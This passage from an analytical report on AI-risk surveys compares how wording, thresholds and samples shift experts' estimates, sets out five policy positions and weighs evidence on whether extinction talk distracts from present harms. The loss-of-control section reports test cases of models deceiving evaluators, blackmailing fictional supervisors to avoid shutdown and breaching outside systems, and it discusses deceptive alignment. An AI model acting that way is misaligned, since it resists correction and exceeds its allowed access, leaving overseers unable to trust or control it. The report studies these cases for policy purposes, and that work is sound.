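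One result complicates Van Erven's complaint. When the question named a mechanism, humans' inability to control advanced AI systems, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, compared with 47% for the general version. The first share should be no higher than the second, because loss of control is only one of the ways in which AI could cause extinction. The gap is about 1.7 times its standard error, so it might be due to chance. At the least, naming a mechanism did not make respondents more sceptical.

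Wording has larger effects in other cases. Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and the combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2047. When they asked about every *occupation*, the date for a 50% chance was 2116. They do not know why the answers differ, and they accept that such effects are a reason not to treat any single answer as an accurate guide. They also cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked. Estimates were far lower when the question included examples of the odds of rare events. Grace and colleagues think that AI researchers would be less affected because they are used to numbers.

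O'Donovan's team gave respondents a blank box instead of asking for forecasts. In their view, asking researchers to forecast treats them as having privileged access to the future and hides how diverse and uncertain their opinions are. The 3.4% figure has since been used as an argument in its own right. Karanam, who did most of the coding of the responses, answers the title question of *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* with "Our survey suggests not". She adds that a larger group worried about the control or alignment of advanced AI.

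An open question measures what comes to mind first, and a person may judge a risk very important without thinking of it first. Portfolio observes that someone can take an extreme risk seriously while worrying more about other problems day to day. When the UCL survey team showed researchers a list of possible negative impacts, the use of people's data without consent was among the three they chose most often. In the same researchers' answers to the open question, privacy appeared in 4.0% and problems with training data in 1.1%. A list reminds people of concerns that they hold but would not volunteer.

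Respondents also had to name a single concern. A researcher who puts a 10% chance on extinction this century and is certain that deepfakes are damaging elections today could reasonably write "deepfakes" when asked what most worries her, and the coder would record misinformation. Some answers did not name a risk of AI at all: 5.1% concerned hype, 5.4% the public's poor understanding of the technology, and 1.0% the possibility that progress might stall.

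The ranking also depends on how the team divided the answers, as it did with the 24 groups in the Delphi study. The team used separate labels for existential risk (3.4%), alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). One answer could carry up to three labels, so the share with at least one of these is between 4.0% and 12.0%. If it were 12.0%, a single category for "advanced AI getting out of hand" would have ranked first, ahead of malicious use. Merging malicious use with misuse would then have put that combined category first.

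Still, neither survey supports the idea that AI researchers are mostly preoccupied with extinction, and the two teams' findings agree more than their headlines suggest. AI Impacts also asked how much concern various scenarios deserve over the next 30 years. In the newer round, 83% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 77% thought the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion. The figures for the two scenarios about powerful AI with badly set goals were 46% and 43%. Misinformation comes near the top of researchers' worries in both surveys, and rogue AI well below it. But the UCL figure does not show that researchers consider rogue AI negligible, since nearly half the AI Impacts sample thought it deserved substantial or extreme concern.

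Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, defended the focus on extinction on narrower grounds. She thinks it is important to know whether most AI researchers see existential risk as a concern, and that at least one survey should find out. That seems right, as long as nobody uses the answer to settle a different question. In her own 2023 survey, 55% of the people asked said that concerns about future risks from AI were due "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" to misunderstandings of AI research, so campaigners on either side could quote the same paper.

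The same caution applies to opinions about what to do. In the newer AI Impacts round, 34% would feel most optimistic about humanity's future if AI progress were slower over the next five years, 34% if it were faster, and 29% if it stayed at the current speed. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a more recent survey of AI researchers in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, meaning work on the most advanced systems. The difference between the two results doesn't show that researchers changed their minds, because a person may welcome faster progress in AI generally and still want the few most advanced projects to slow down.

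### How the threshold moves the answer

In the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, experts' estimates depended heavily on how much harm the question specified. The median expert gave a 62% chance to an AI-driven event causing 50 deaths or USD 100 billion in damage by 2050. For a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population by the same date, the median was between 1% and 5%, depending on how fast AI progresses. The panel and method were the same for both questions, so a reader's impression of how alarmed these experts are would depend on which result they saw.

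The lower threshold for deaths is so low that a single plane crash or a failure in a hospital network could pass it. Panellists most often expected the event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. The 62% is therefore almost no guide to the risk of extinction, and an official who quotes it beside the AI safety leaders' 25% would be comparing a probable event on the scale of an industrial accident with humans losing control.

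Respondents also drew the threshold for "extinction or disempowerment" in different places. Among the safety leaders, one put extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment much more likely. Others would not count a future as disempowerment so long as human values still shaped it, even with AI systems in charge. The question left out the word "AI", and one respondent attributed most of their estimate to the indirect effects of new technology, such as nuclear war after a social collapse. So part of the 25% is not about AI systems escaping control, and the size of that part is unknown.

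Public summaries tend to drop these distinctions. Aaron Scher's claim that researchers see about a 10% chance that AI "kills us all" matches the median of the newer AI Impacts round. If that is his source, he left out the possibility that people survive but lose power. Disempowerment need not involve mass death, which may be why national security professionals seemed pessimistic about control but fairly calm about casualties. A third of them expected AI to be irreversibly beyond human control within ten years, but fewer than half gave even a 5% chance to 10 million deaths by 2050.

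The share of voters who put a risk in their top three depends partly on how many risks are on the list. If people picked at random, each of the Delphi study's 24 risks would be picked by 12.5% of voters, while each item on a list of eight would be picked by 37.5%. Adversarial misuse made the top three for 72% of security professionals, and weapons and cyberattacks did for 26.8% of voters in the Delphi study, but much of that gap could come from the options each group was given. The question put to the security professionals also favored adversarial misuse, because asking about threats to US national security brings adversaries to mind.

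### How the sample moves the answer

Almost the same question about extinction has produced medians from 5% to around 50% among different groups. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at Harvard University whose organisers adapted the AI Impacts wording. Before the event began, the audience's median answer fell in the 40% to 60% band, and the mean was 50.5%. AI researchers in 2023 had given a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. People who attend an evening event on AI and extinction are likely to be worried already, which probably explains much of the gap. It does not explain all of it, because the organisers also added wording about "unimpeded" development, offered bands instead of a free number, and asked more than two years later.

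The safety leaders' median of 25% lies between the figures for the researchers and the Harvard audience. Safety researchers tend to lean towards concern, and the organisers chose whom to invite from among them. One critic complained that the invitations favoured a single school of thought within AI safety and that widely read memos had promoted some of the answers beforehand. An organiser accepted that the group leaned towards certain views, as one would expect at a meeting on existential risk, but doubted that the memos had much effect. The median is a useful record of what these specialists believe but a poor estimate of the views of AI experts in general.

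Selection can also bias results the other way. Researchers who publish at AI conferences have chosen to work on the technology, and the review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may over-represent people optimistic about the field's potential. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at Hugging Face, told Scientific American that the AI Impacts sample left out the main conferences on AI ethics. She ignored her invitation, as she does most emails from strangers asking her to do more work, and she suspects that junior people, who get fewer emails, are more likely to reply.

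Low response rates make such effects hard to rule out. AI Impacts heard from 15% of those it contacted in 2023 and about 10% in 2024. The UCL team analysed surveys from roughly 4% of the people it emailed. If, for example, 51% of the tenth who replied put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, but only 30% of the other nine-tenths would have done so, the true figure for the whole population would be 32%. A larger sample would not help, because a survey of 100,000 people can have the same gap between those who answer and those who don't.

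Grace and colleagues looked for such a gap in the 2023 round. They paid participants and kept the subject of the survey vague in the invitation, so that strong views about extinction would not affect who took part. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought extensively about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so committed campaigners probably did not dominate the sample. Respondents who had thought more about AI risks gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes. Thinking about the risks may raise people's estimates, or people who are already worried may think about them more.

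Staff of the companies that build the most advanced AI systems are thinly represented in all the large samples. According to Portfolio, the AI Impacts team thinks its 2024 sample underweights them, because those companies have been publishing less at the conferences it recruits from. In the UCL sample, 77% of respondents worked at universities or research organisations. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news article, describes a series of video interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at at least 10%. These interviews cannot fill the gap in the surveys, because the producer, a non-profit called Palisade Research, recruited through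 its own contacts and says that safety staff are over-represented.

An article about a survey can report only some of its results. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, a trade-press article, reports the result of an earlier Forecasting Research Institute tournament as about a 3% chance that AI causes human extinction this century. That was the median among AI specialists, while superforecasters in the same tournament gave 0.38%, about an eighth as much.

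Which group looks most worried depends on the question. Superforecasters are not always calmer than experts. On the 2026 question about 50 deaths or USD 100 billion, they gave a higher probability than the experts did, and the public gave the lowest. But when O'Donovan and colleagues compared their results with a survey by the UK's Office for National Statistics, 28% of the public and only 9% of the researchers thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. A statement such as "experts are more concerned than the public" therefore means little without the questions they were asked.

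### A worked comparison: two estimates for about 2031

An official who wants to know the chance of a very serious AI harm in the next five years might find two sources. The Delphi panel estimated a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave no direct figure for 2031, but its answers imply a rough one. The median expert estimated a 62% chance of a harm event by 2050 and a 25% chance that such an event, if it happens, will happen by 2031. Multiplying the two gives 0.62 × 0.25 = 0.155, or about 16%. For superforecasters, the same calculation gives 0.70 × 0.25 = 17.5%.

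| | Forecasting Research Institute panel | Delphi panel |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum harm | An event with 50 deaths or USD 100 billion in damage | More than a million deaths, more than USD 100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale intangible damage |
| Cause | AI of any kind | Dangerous capabilities only |
| Period | By 2031 | 2025–2030 |
| Conditions | None | No additional measures against AI risks |
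| Type of average | Product of two medians | Mean |
| Result | About 16% | 21.5% |

The institute's event has the lower estimated probability, but it ought to be much more likely than a catastrophe from one category out of 24, because it needs far fewer deaths and can come from any AI cause.

The word "event" probably explains much of this. The institute's panel had to imagine a single incident, such as an attack or an infrastructure failure. The Delphi panel rated all the harm over a five-year period, so thousands of separate frauds and intrusions could together pass its money threshold even if none was an event of that size. The scale also includes intangible harms, such as the damage to democracy and privacy that IDM lists, which can build up without anyone dying.

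The conditions differ too. The 21.5% Delphi figure assumes business as usual, and it fell to 12% with pragmatic mitigations. The institute's forecasters had to allow for whatever governments and companies will actually do. Their 16% lies between the two Delphi figures, so the difference in conditions alone could explain the numerical gap. It would still leave unexplained why the easier event was not rated far more likely.

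Reporting a mean instead of a median shifts the result in the same direction. In the newer AI Impacts round, the mean was 18.3% and the median 10%, because a minority gave very high answers. If the Delphi answers were skewed to the same degree, their median would be about 12%. This is only a guess by analogy, and the actual median can be calculated from the study's open data.

The Delphi format may also have affected the estimates. An expert with no firm view who spread the 100 points evenly over the five levels would put 20 on "catastrophic", which is close to the panel's average for dangerous capabilities. But the averages for other risks were well below 20, so the experts were not simply spreading their points evenly.

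The calculation is rough, because the product of two medians need not equal the median of the products. For example, three forecasters might give the event a 30%, 62% and 90% chance of happening by 2050, and a 40%, 25% and 10% chance of happening by 2031 if it happens at all. The medians, 62% and 25%, again multiply to 15.5%, but the forecasters' own probabilities for 2031 are 12%, 15.5% and 9%, with a median of 12%. The institute could remove this uncertainty by multiplying each forecaster's answers before taking the median.

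Timing doesn't explain the difference between the two estimates. The Delphi panel finished in November 2025, about half a year before the institute's panel answered. AI systems became more capable in between, which should have raised the later estimate if it had any effect.

One person can consistently believe both numbers only by accepting that much of the Delphi figure is gradual damage. Any sudden catastrophe in the Delphi sense would also count as an event for the institute. If we treat the two end dates as the same and ignore the differences in conditions and averages, sudden catastrophes can therefore make up at most 15.5 of the 21.5 points. At least 6 points, more than a quarter, must then be gradual harm. An official who finds that share implausibly low or high has a reason to trust one of the panels less.

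The two figures therefore suit different decisions. An agency that plans emergency response should start from the institute's 16%, because it covers events an emergency service would have to handle, though it includes events with as few as 50 deaths. The Delphi estimate is more useful to a finance ministry concerned with accumulated losses or an election authority concerned with slow damage to trust. Averaging the two figures to 19% would give a probability for a harm that neither panel had in mind.

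## The main positions on which risk comes first

To learn why experts are worried and what they would do first, an official has to read the arguments they make under their own names, because survey percentages show only how worried they are. Most of these experts defend one or more of five positions. Four of the positions each put a particular danger first: loss of control, misuse, concentration of power, or harms already under way. Supporters of the fifth expect AI to spread slowly, as earlier technologies did, and want society to prepare for shocks in general. Some well-known experts hold several positions. Yoshua Bengio, for example, warns about loss of control, misuse, and the struggle for dominance between states and between companies.

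### Loss of control first

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) gave the starkest version of this argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, they argue that AI will not stop improving at the human level and that goals set in training may not last once a system can rewrite itself. They say engineers could not spot the change, because they grow neural networks instead of designing them and cannot read a network's plans. New Humanist's *He who fights monsters... and AI* adds that a wrong goal is dangerous because, whatever a system is trying to achieve, more resources would help and people might get in the way. Specialists call this instrumental convergence.

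Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, is less certain. In September 2026 he told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate, but added that nobody knows how to estimate it. In Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), he calls such numbers a "wild guess". He argues for caution whatever the number, because people have never made anything smarter than themselves and so have no experience from which to predict what would happen. Bengio told Canada's House of Commons in March 2026 that models able to evade human control were "on the horizon". He worries most about systems that act instead of only answering questions.

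The best evidence for this position comes from tests. TVW reports that models have tried to deceive their evaluators and, in simulations, have tried to blackmail fictional supervisors to avoid being shut down. Financial Express' *Apocalypse vs acceleration* reports that, after the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed that their own models had also got into, or affected, the systems of outside organisations. These cases are good evidence that capable models break rules and cross boundaries, but much weaker evidence for the MIRI argument's claim that a model would hold on to a goal of its own and pursue it against everyone's efforts to stop it.

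People who hold this position want to slow or stop work on the most advanced systems, though they differ over how far to go. Yudkowsky wrote in 2023 that if a country broke limits on computing power, other countries should be willing to destroy its data centres by air strike. Bengio wants a slowdown to give society time to prepare protections.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object that organisations hand over responsibility in stages, so a system that misreads commands badly enough to cause a catastrophe should fail earlier, when less is at stake. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would switch it off and redesign it long before anyone let it run something important.

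The standard reply is that a system could be deceptively aligned, behaving well during testing and causing harm once it has enough power. Staged testing would not catch such a system. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that some deception has already appeared in leading models, but they consider it an engineering problem, since testers can examine a model's internals and use better AI to detect deception. Neither side has shown whether detection will keep pace with it. The Hugging Face attack also exposes a gap in the argument from staged adoption, because it happened during a test. Tests need containment even if they would eventually filter out every dangerous system.

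### Misuse in cyberattacks and biology first

Many AI researchers worry more about people using AI to attack others than about AI itself turning on people. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had blocked a request for help with research on mutations that would make the chikungunya virus progressively more harmful. *How AI could put humanity at risk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) notes that such requests are hard to judge because the same work could lead to better vaccines. The article also describes a 2025 study by the research organisation RAND, whose researchers thought AI could transform the design of synthetic pathogens but imagined an attack that people planned and carried out. They did not think AI could currently cause the use of nuclear weapons, because command systems have safeguards.

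Jeff Alstott said in RAND's *Is AI an Existential Risk?* (2024) that the resurrection of smallpox "keeps me up at night". He explained that lack of knowledge has historically been one of the main barriers to making biological weapons, and that AI could supply that knowledge. Steph Guerra, also at RAND, told *WIRED* in late 2026 that tools that help scientists plan experiments could cut the time and expertise a destructive project needs.

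The position has supporters in both US parties. Currier (2026), in *A.I. Is a National Security Risk. We Aren’t Doing Nearly Enough*, reproduces the opening of a New York Times article by Dean Ball and a co-author. The two worked on AI policy under presidents of different parties but agree that AI poses immediate risks to national security and that Washington lacks urgency.

People who put misuse first disagree about whether to restrict which models companies can release or to protect the targets of attacks. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to protect the targets, and use phishing as their example. A request for a persuasive email looks the same whether it is for marketing or fraud, because the harmful plan exists only in the attacker's own software. They argue that training the model to refuse would block honest users and barely slow a determined criminal, while email filters, secure browsers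 and staff training work whoever wrote the message. For biology, the equivalent is screening people who try to buy dangerous materials and equipment. They add that information about bioweapons is already online, so AI-assisted bioterrorism is as much an internet risk as an "AI risk".

Filtering and screening work better against phishing than against pathogens. A filter that misses one fraudulent email in a thousand is still very useful, but a screening system that misses one dangerous order in a thousand might not be. If lack of knowledge used to stop most would-be attackers, controls on materials have never had to stop them alone. OpenAI's o3 outperformed most experts at troubleshooting virology protocols, which suggests that coaching from a model differs from looking something up. A biosecurity agency therefore has good reason to want limits on the help models give as well as screening,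 even if an email provider needs only a filter.

In cybersecurity, the answer may depend on timing. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that AI tends to favour defenders, who can find and fix flaws in their own systems first. Google has used language models to find bugs in open-source software. They opposed restricting these abilities "unless this offense-defense balance changes". Mediafax reports that Kapoor has since told *WIRED* that AI could give attackers a temporary advantage over the next few years, because defences take time to adapt. He may still expect defenders to win in the long run, but even a temporary advantage for attackers would justify paying for defences now.

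### Concentration of power first

Yann LeCun and Bengio both fear concentrated power but disagree about most of its implications. LeCun calls centralised control the biggest danger because AI "will mediate all of our information diet". If most people get their news and answers through a few AI systems, whoever runs those systems can influence what people believe. Bengio is more concerned with rivalry. He told *WIRED* that the race between the United States and China is a fight for dominance, and he says the same of competition between companies.

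Others have economic reasons. Jonathan Welburn of RAND described a worst case in which the owners of capital also own the new technology, the wealth it creates and the power to make decisions. He thought this would be temporary but could do harm for generations. In an August 2026 manifesto, Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, called control by a single company or government a bigger danger than the ones that dominate the debate. He has an obvious interest, since Meta competes with the companies that lead the field and would bear the cost of new restrictions.

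This position has less direct evidence than the first two, and its supporters mostly reason from history. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the computer worms of the 2000s, which spread widely because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows. If thousands of services relied on the same AI model, one flaw would expose them all. The Delphi panel rated power centralisation among the most severe risks, but that rating reflects a fear common among specialists rather than observed cases.

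LeCun's worry about concentrated power leads most naturally to more suppliers and more openly available models, while Bengio's worry leads to slower development of the most advanced models. Open release takes control away from a few companies, but it also lets attackers obtain copies of the models. If only a handful of actors had powerful AI, governments could monitor them, but those actors would hold the power LeCun fears. New Humanist warns that fear could also centralise control, because frightened democracies sometimes adopt emergency powers and suspend freedoms.

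Narayanan and Kapoor argue that limits on access to AI would not hold, because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, costs keep falling, and malicious actors can ignore licensing rules. This is a strong reason not to rely on limits permanently, but a weaker reason to reject them for a year or two, since even a limit that eventually fails can give people time to secure hospitals or power grids. Whether that time is worth the extra concentration of power depends on how well governments would use it.

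### Present harms and unsafe deployment first

The software company Epic made a tool for hospitals to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It performed well in the company's tests, but in hospital use it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so during testing it relied partly on diagnoses that doctors had already made. People can see this danger without a theory of superintelligence, and a more careful test in real hospitals would have revealed it.

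Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, wants this kind of scrutiny for far more dangerous uses. A former safety specialist at OpenAI, she warns that using current models to operate nuclear systems could cause catastrophic failures, and she wants evidence of how a system fails before anyone relies on it. She objects that people often discuss human extinction without quantifiable evidence, while specific technical dangers need rigorous assessment. A nuclear accident would be a very large harm, so it would be a caricature to say that she puts small harms ahead of large ones.

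Others in this group focus on discrimination, work and education. Narayanan and Kapoor have counted about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do, including who will commit a crime and who will mistreat a child. People can lose their liberty or their family because of a biased prediction. Natalie Foster of the Economic Security Project doesn't think whole professions are bound to disappear, but she fears that the jobs that replace lost ones will lack existing social protections. John DeNero, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, sees students turning to AI sooner instead of working through problems themselves. He says a generation could fail to master basic academic concepts if schools take ten years to adapt.

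People who take this view would start with testing before deployment, enforcement of existing law and protection for workers. These measures are more practical because regulators already exist for medicine, employment and nuclear power. An official can check whether a hospital tool misses fewer cases next year, but it is much harder to check whether a policy reduces the risk of extinction.

The main objection is that documented harm is a poor guide to harm that hasn't happened yet. The 2019 report on pandemic preparation warned of a respiratory pathogen that could kill 50 to 80 million people. Months before COVID-19, a health ministry that ranked threats by their recent victims would have put that pathogen near the bottom of its list. Defenders of this position can reply that today's harms also weaken society's ability to deal with later ones. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential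 Risk Factor* (2022) argues in detail that existing systems can worsen other threats to humanity. Benjamin Boudreaux of RAND similarly worries that international competition over AI could make it harder to respond to another pandemic or to climate change. The link is plausible, but the 2022 paper leaves the likelihoods for later research, so a funder can't yet tell how much reducing discrimination would lower the risk of a catastrophe.

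### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor also count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the term doesn't mean minor. Their argument depends on the difference between inventing a method, building products with it, and getting people and organisations to change how they work. The last stage is slow. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. These figures are now two years old, and Narayanan and Kapoor say it is important to keep measuring the speed of adoption.

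"AI as Normal Technology" argues that if slow adoption gives people and institutions decades to adjust, a sudden loss of control is unlikely, and the gravest problems will come from people using AI for their own ends. Inequality, mass surveillance, the decline of the free press and the concentration of power then become "far more important" than the catastrophic risks. The paper calls catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that nobody knows whether the true risk is above zero and that research could settle it. It compares this risk with the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the uncertainty. Measurements couldn't resolve the risk of nuclear war in the same way, because it depends on events that haven't happened yet.

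Their main policy is resilience, which they want governments to build before harm occurs. They divide the measures into four groups.

| Group of measures | Examples | If AI could escape human control |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthening society in general | Support for a free press and fair labour markets | Still useful |
| Building the capacity to respond | Research funding, transparency rules for developers, technical experts in government | Still useful |
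| Preparing specific defences | Early-warning systems, reporting of adverse events, protection for whistleblowers | Still useful |
| Spreading access and control | Competition, open models, several regulators instead of one | Could make control harder |

They hope that people in every camp can support the first three groups. They recommend the fourth cautiously, provided policymakers stay ready to change course. Officials should examine the fourth group most closely, because a government that changes its mind cannot recall an open model.

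*AI is not normal technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes the central inference that AI must resemble earlier technologies if its effects arrive gradually at first, as they may well do. Narayanan and Kapoor treat past patterns as a default that they would give up if specific evidence pointed the other way. That is a reasonable starting point, but it makes their position only as good as their willingness to update, on which they have a fair record. In their autumn 2026 essay, *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, they write that Dario Amodei's claim about agent swarms taking over the internet is not obviously impossible and deserves study, and that policymakers may be "drastically underinvesting" in protection against AI risks. By contrast, Narayanan described preparation for catastrophic risks as "on track" in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World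 Bank. Narayanan and Kapoor still think that warnings of extinction are sincere but wrong.

A practical difficulty is that governments have been bad at resilience, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge. They blame voters for rewarding relief more than preparation. If ministries ignored most of the advice they received on pandemics, they may ignore advice on AI as well. One writer who agrees that AI's economic effects look normal so far has argued that its cyber and biological risks justify "extraordinary" measures, such as restrictions on what companies can release. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026). Stephen Downes, a blogger who disagrees with them, summarises their three objections: such measures restrict people because of harms that nobody has demonstrated, limit the freedom of actors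 who are not directly responsible, and bypass the normal processes of government. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that making ordinary policy work is hard, but they think the effort would help with other technologies too, according to a passage quoted by the Berkman Klein Center under the same title (2026). That doesn't help much if a dangerous capability arrives before policy improves.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that AI is a "normal technology" doesn't support opponents of regulation, who sometimes borrow the phrase. A legal scholar points out in a Jotwell review that the argument does not extend to laws on existing harms, such as deepfakes or job losses. Narayanan and Kapoor call the choice between regulation and the spread of AI a false one.

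### Does talk of extinction draw attention from present harms?

People who put present harms first often also claim that warnings of extinction do damage by distracting from everything else. In 2023 the journal *Nature* ran an editorial urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on how people argue about risk in public, uses that editorial as its main example of critics who want to push the subject aside. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a UK House of Lords committee also thought that exaggerated fears must not distract policymakers, though it would not rule out a catastrophe.

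The claim that talk of extinction distracts from AI's present harms depends on several steps all being true. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) criticizes one version, in which such talk increases hype and investment in AI, and the hype then draws attention from real harms. But the release of ChatGPT might have caused both the investment and the fear. Even if the fear did feed the hype, hype need not reduce the effort spent on present harms, and companies have shown strong concern about immediate harms that affect their brands.

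Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested a different link, between what ordinary people read about AI and what they worry about. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), they ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the US and 1,500 in the UK. One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another read about immediate harms such as bias, and a third read about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various harms, how likely those harms are within ten years, and how large their impact would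 be.

The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the ratings. The last column gives the probability of seeing a difference at least this large by chance if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the number of tests. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
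| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people more worried about existential harm but did not consistently make them less worried about immediate harm. The only result that suggests distraction is a fall of 0.42 points in worry about immediate harm in Study 2, which narrowly misses the usual standard for statistical significance. The fall did not recur in Study 3, which was larger (4,800 participants, compared with 3,000). A rough calculation from the published figures gives a plausible range for Study 3 from a fall of 0.2 points to a rise of 0.4. If reading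 about extinction makes people take present harms less seriously, the effect is probably small.

Across the groups, people also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, and AI as more capable of causing them. They rated the potential impact of both kinds of harm as about equal. SciTechDaily's headline, *Today’s AI Risks Are Scarier Than Doomsday Predictions, Study Finds* (2025), therefore overstates the findings. The website reprinted the university's press release, in which Gilardi says the debate shouldn't be "either-or".

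The experiments are weak evidence about legislators, regulators or funders, because the participants were members of the public who could become more concerned about every risk without having to choose between them. A committee chair with one free afternoon has to choose between a hearing on bioweapons and one on biased hiring software, even if both seem very worrying. The participants also read a handful of headlines in one sitting, which is very different from years of news coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but says it leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention. It contrasts the Zurich study with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas have made documented harms less visible.

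The evidence about the media and the research community is mostly anecdotal, but some of it favours the critics. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that the summer's hacking by AI agents drew far less coverage than the resignation in September 2026 of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could kill everyone. They also offer an innocent explanation, that hacks are in the news every day and this one did no known harm to ordinary people. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci gave a keynote at a large AI conference in 2025 called "Are We Having the Wrong Nightmares About AI?". Futurism's *Fear and Loathing* reports that when an audience member said the immediate risks, such as chatbot addiction, were already known, she replied that she rarely saw anyone discuss them. In Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, the linguist Emily Bender complains about whose expertise the news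 treats as authoritative. Prospect adds that journalists believe people in the industry and ignore the critics.

Talk of extinction also seems to attract less attention than its critics fear. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on an effective altruism forum, describes a randomised trial by the Social Change Lab in March 2026. Its 3,467 British participants read about different AI harms and reported how willing they were to act. Extinction came last, scoring 14 out of 100. In Gallup polls, only about half a percent of Americans name AI or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. Most people pay too little attention to AI for one of its risks to draw much attention away from another.

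The warnings also don't always benefit the industry. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* notes that US politicians responded to the Anthropic researchers' warnings by calling for hearings and for pauses in data centre construction, which could cost the companies a great deal. In this case, talk of extinction drew political attention to AI, including to concrete matters such as construction.

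*Attention on existential risk from AI*, a post on the same effective altruism forum, criticises people on both sides of this dispute for asserting their view without evidence. A researcher could get better evidence by sorting AI-related bills and foundation grants by subject, then checking whether work on discrimination, fraud and labour shrank or grew as warnings of extinction increased. US state legislatures alone considered 700 such bills in 2024, and foundations publish many of their grants. An official can run a smaller check now by finding out whether money for a new programme on catastrophic risk would come out of the budget for enforcing existing law. If so, the two compete for money in that office, whatever the public thinks.

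## Finding out what the experts disagree about

When one adviser puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% and another puts it at 20%, what an official should do depends on why they disagree. If the two mean different things by "catastrophe", they can quickly fix that by agreeing on a definition. If they expect AI to improve at different speeds, the official needs a better forecast, or a plan that works at either speed. None of these remedies will help if one adviser cares most about deaths and the other about rights.

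### Five questions for two advisers

The official can look for the source of a disagreement by putting the same five questions to both advisers.

1. *Definitions.* What exactly would have to happen for the forecast to come true? Write down the threshold, the end date and what counts as caused by AI.
2. *AI progress.* How capable will AI be by that date, and how sure is the adviser?
3. *Harm given progress.* If AI does become that capable, how likely is the harm? Each adviser should answer for the level of progress the other expects as well as for their own.
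4. *Timing.* If the harm comes, when? Two people can agree that it will happen eventually and differ over whether it will happen in this decade or in three centuries.
5. *Values.* If both advisers agreed on every probability, would they still spend the money differently?

The official then replaces one adviser's answer with the other's, one question at a time, and recalculates. The answer that changes the estimate most is the *crux*, the main source of the disagreement. Doing this in both directions helps, because a fact that would persuade one adviser may barely affect the other's view.

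### How much the pace of AI can explain

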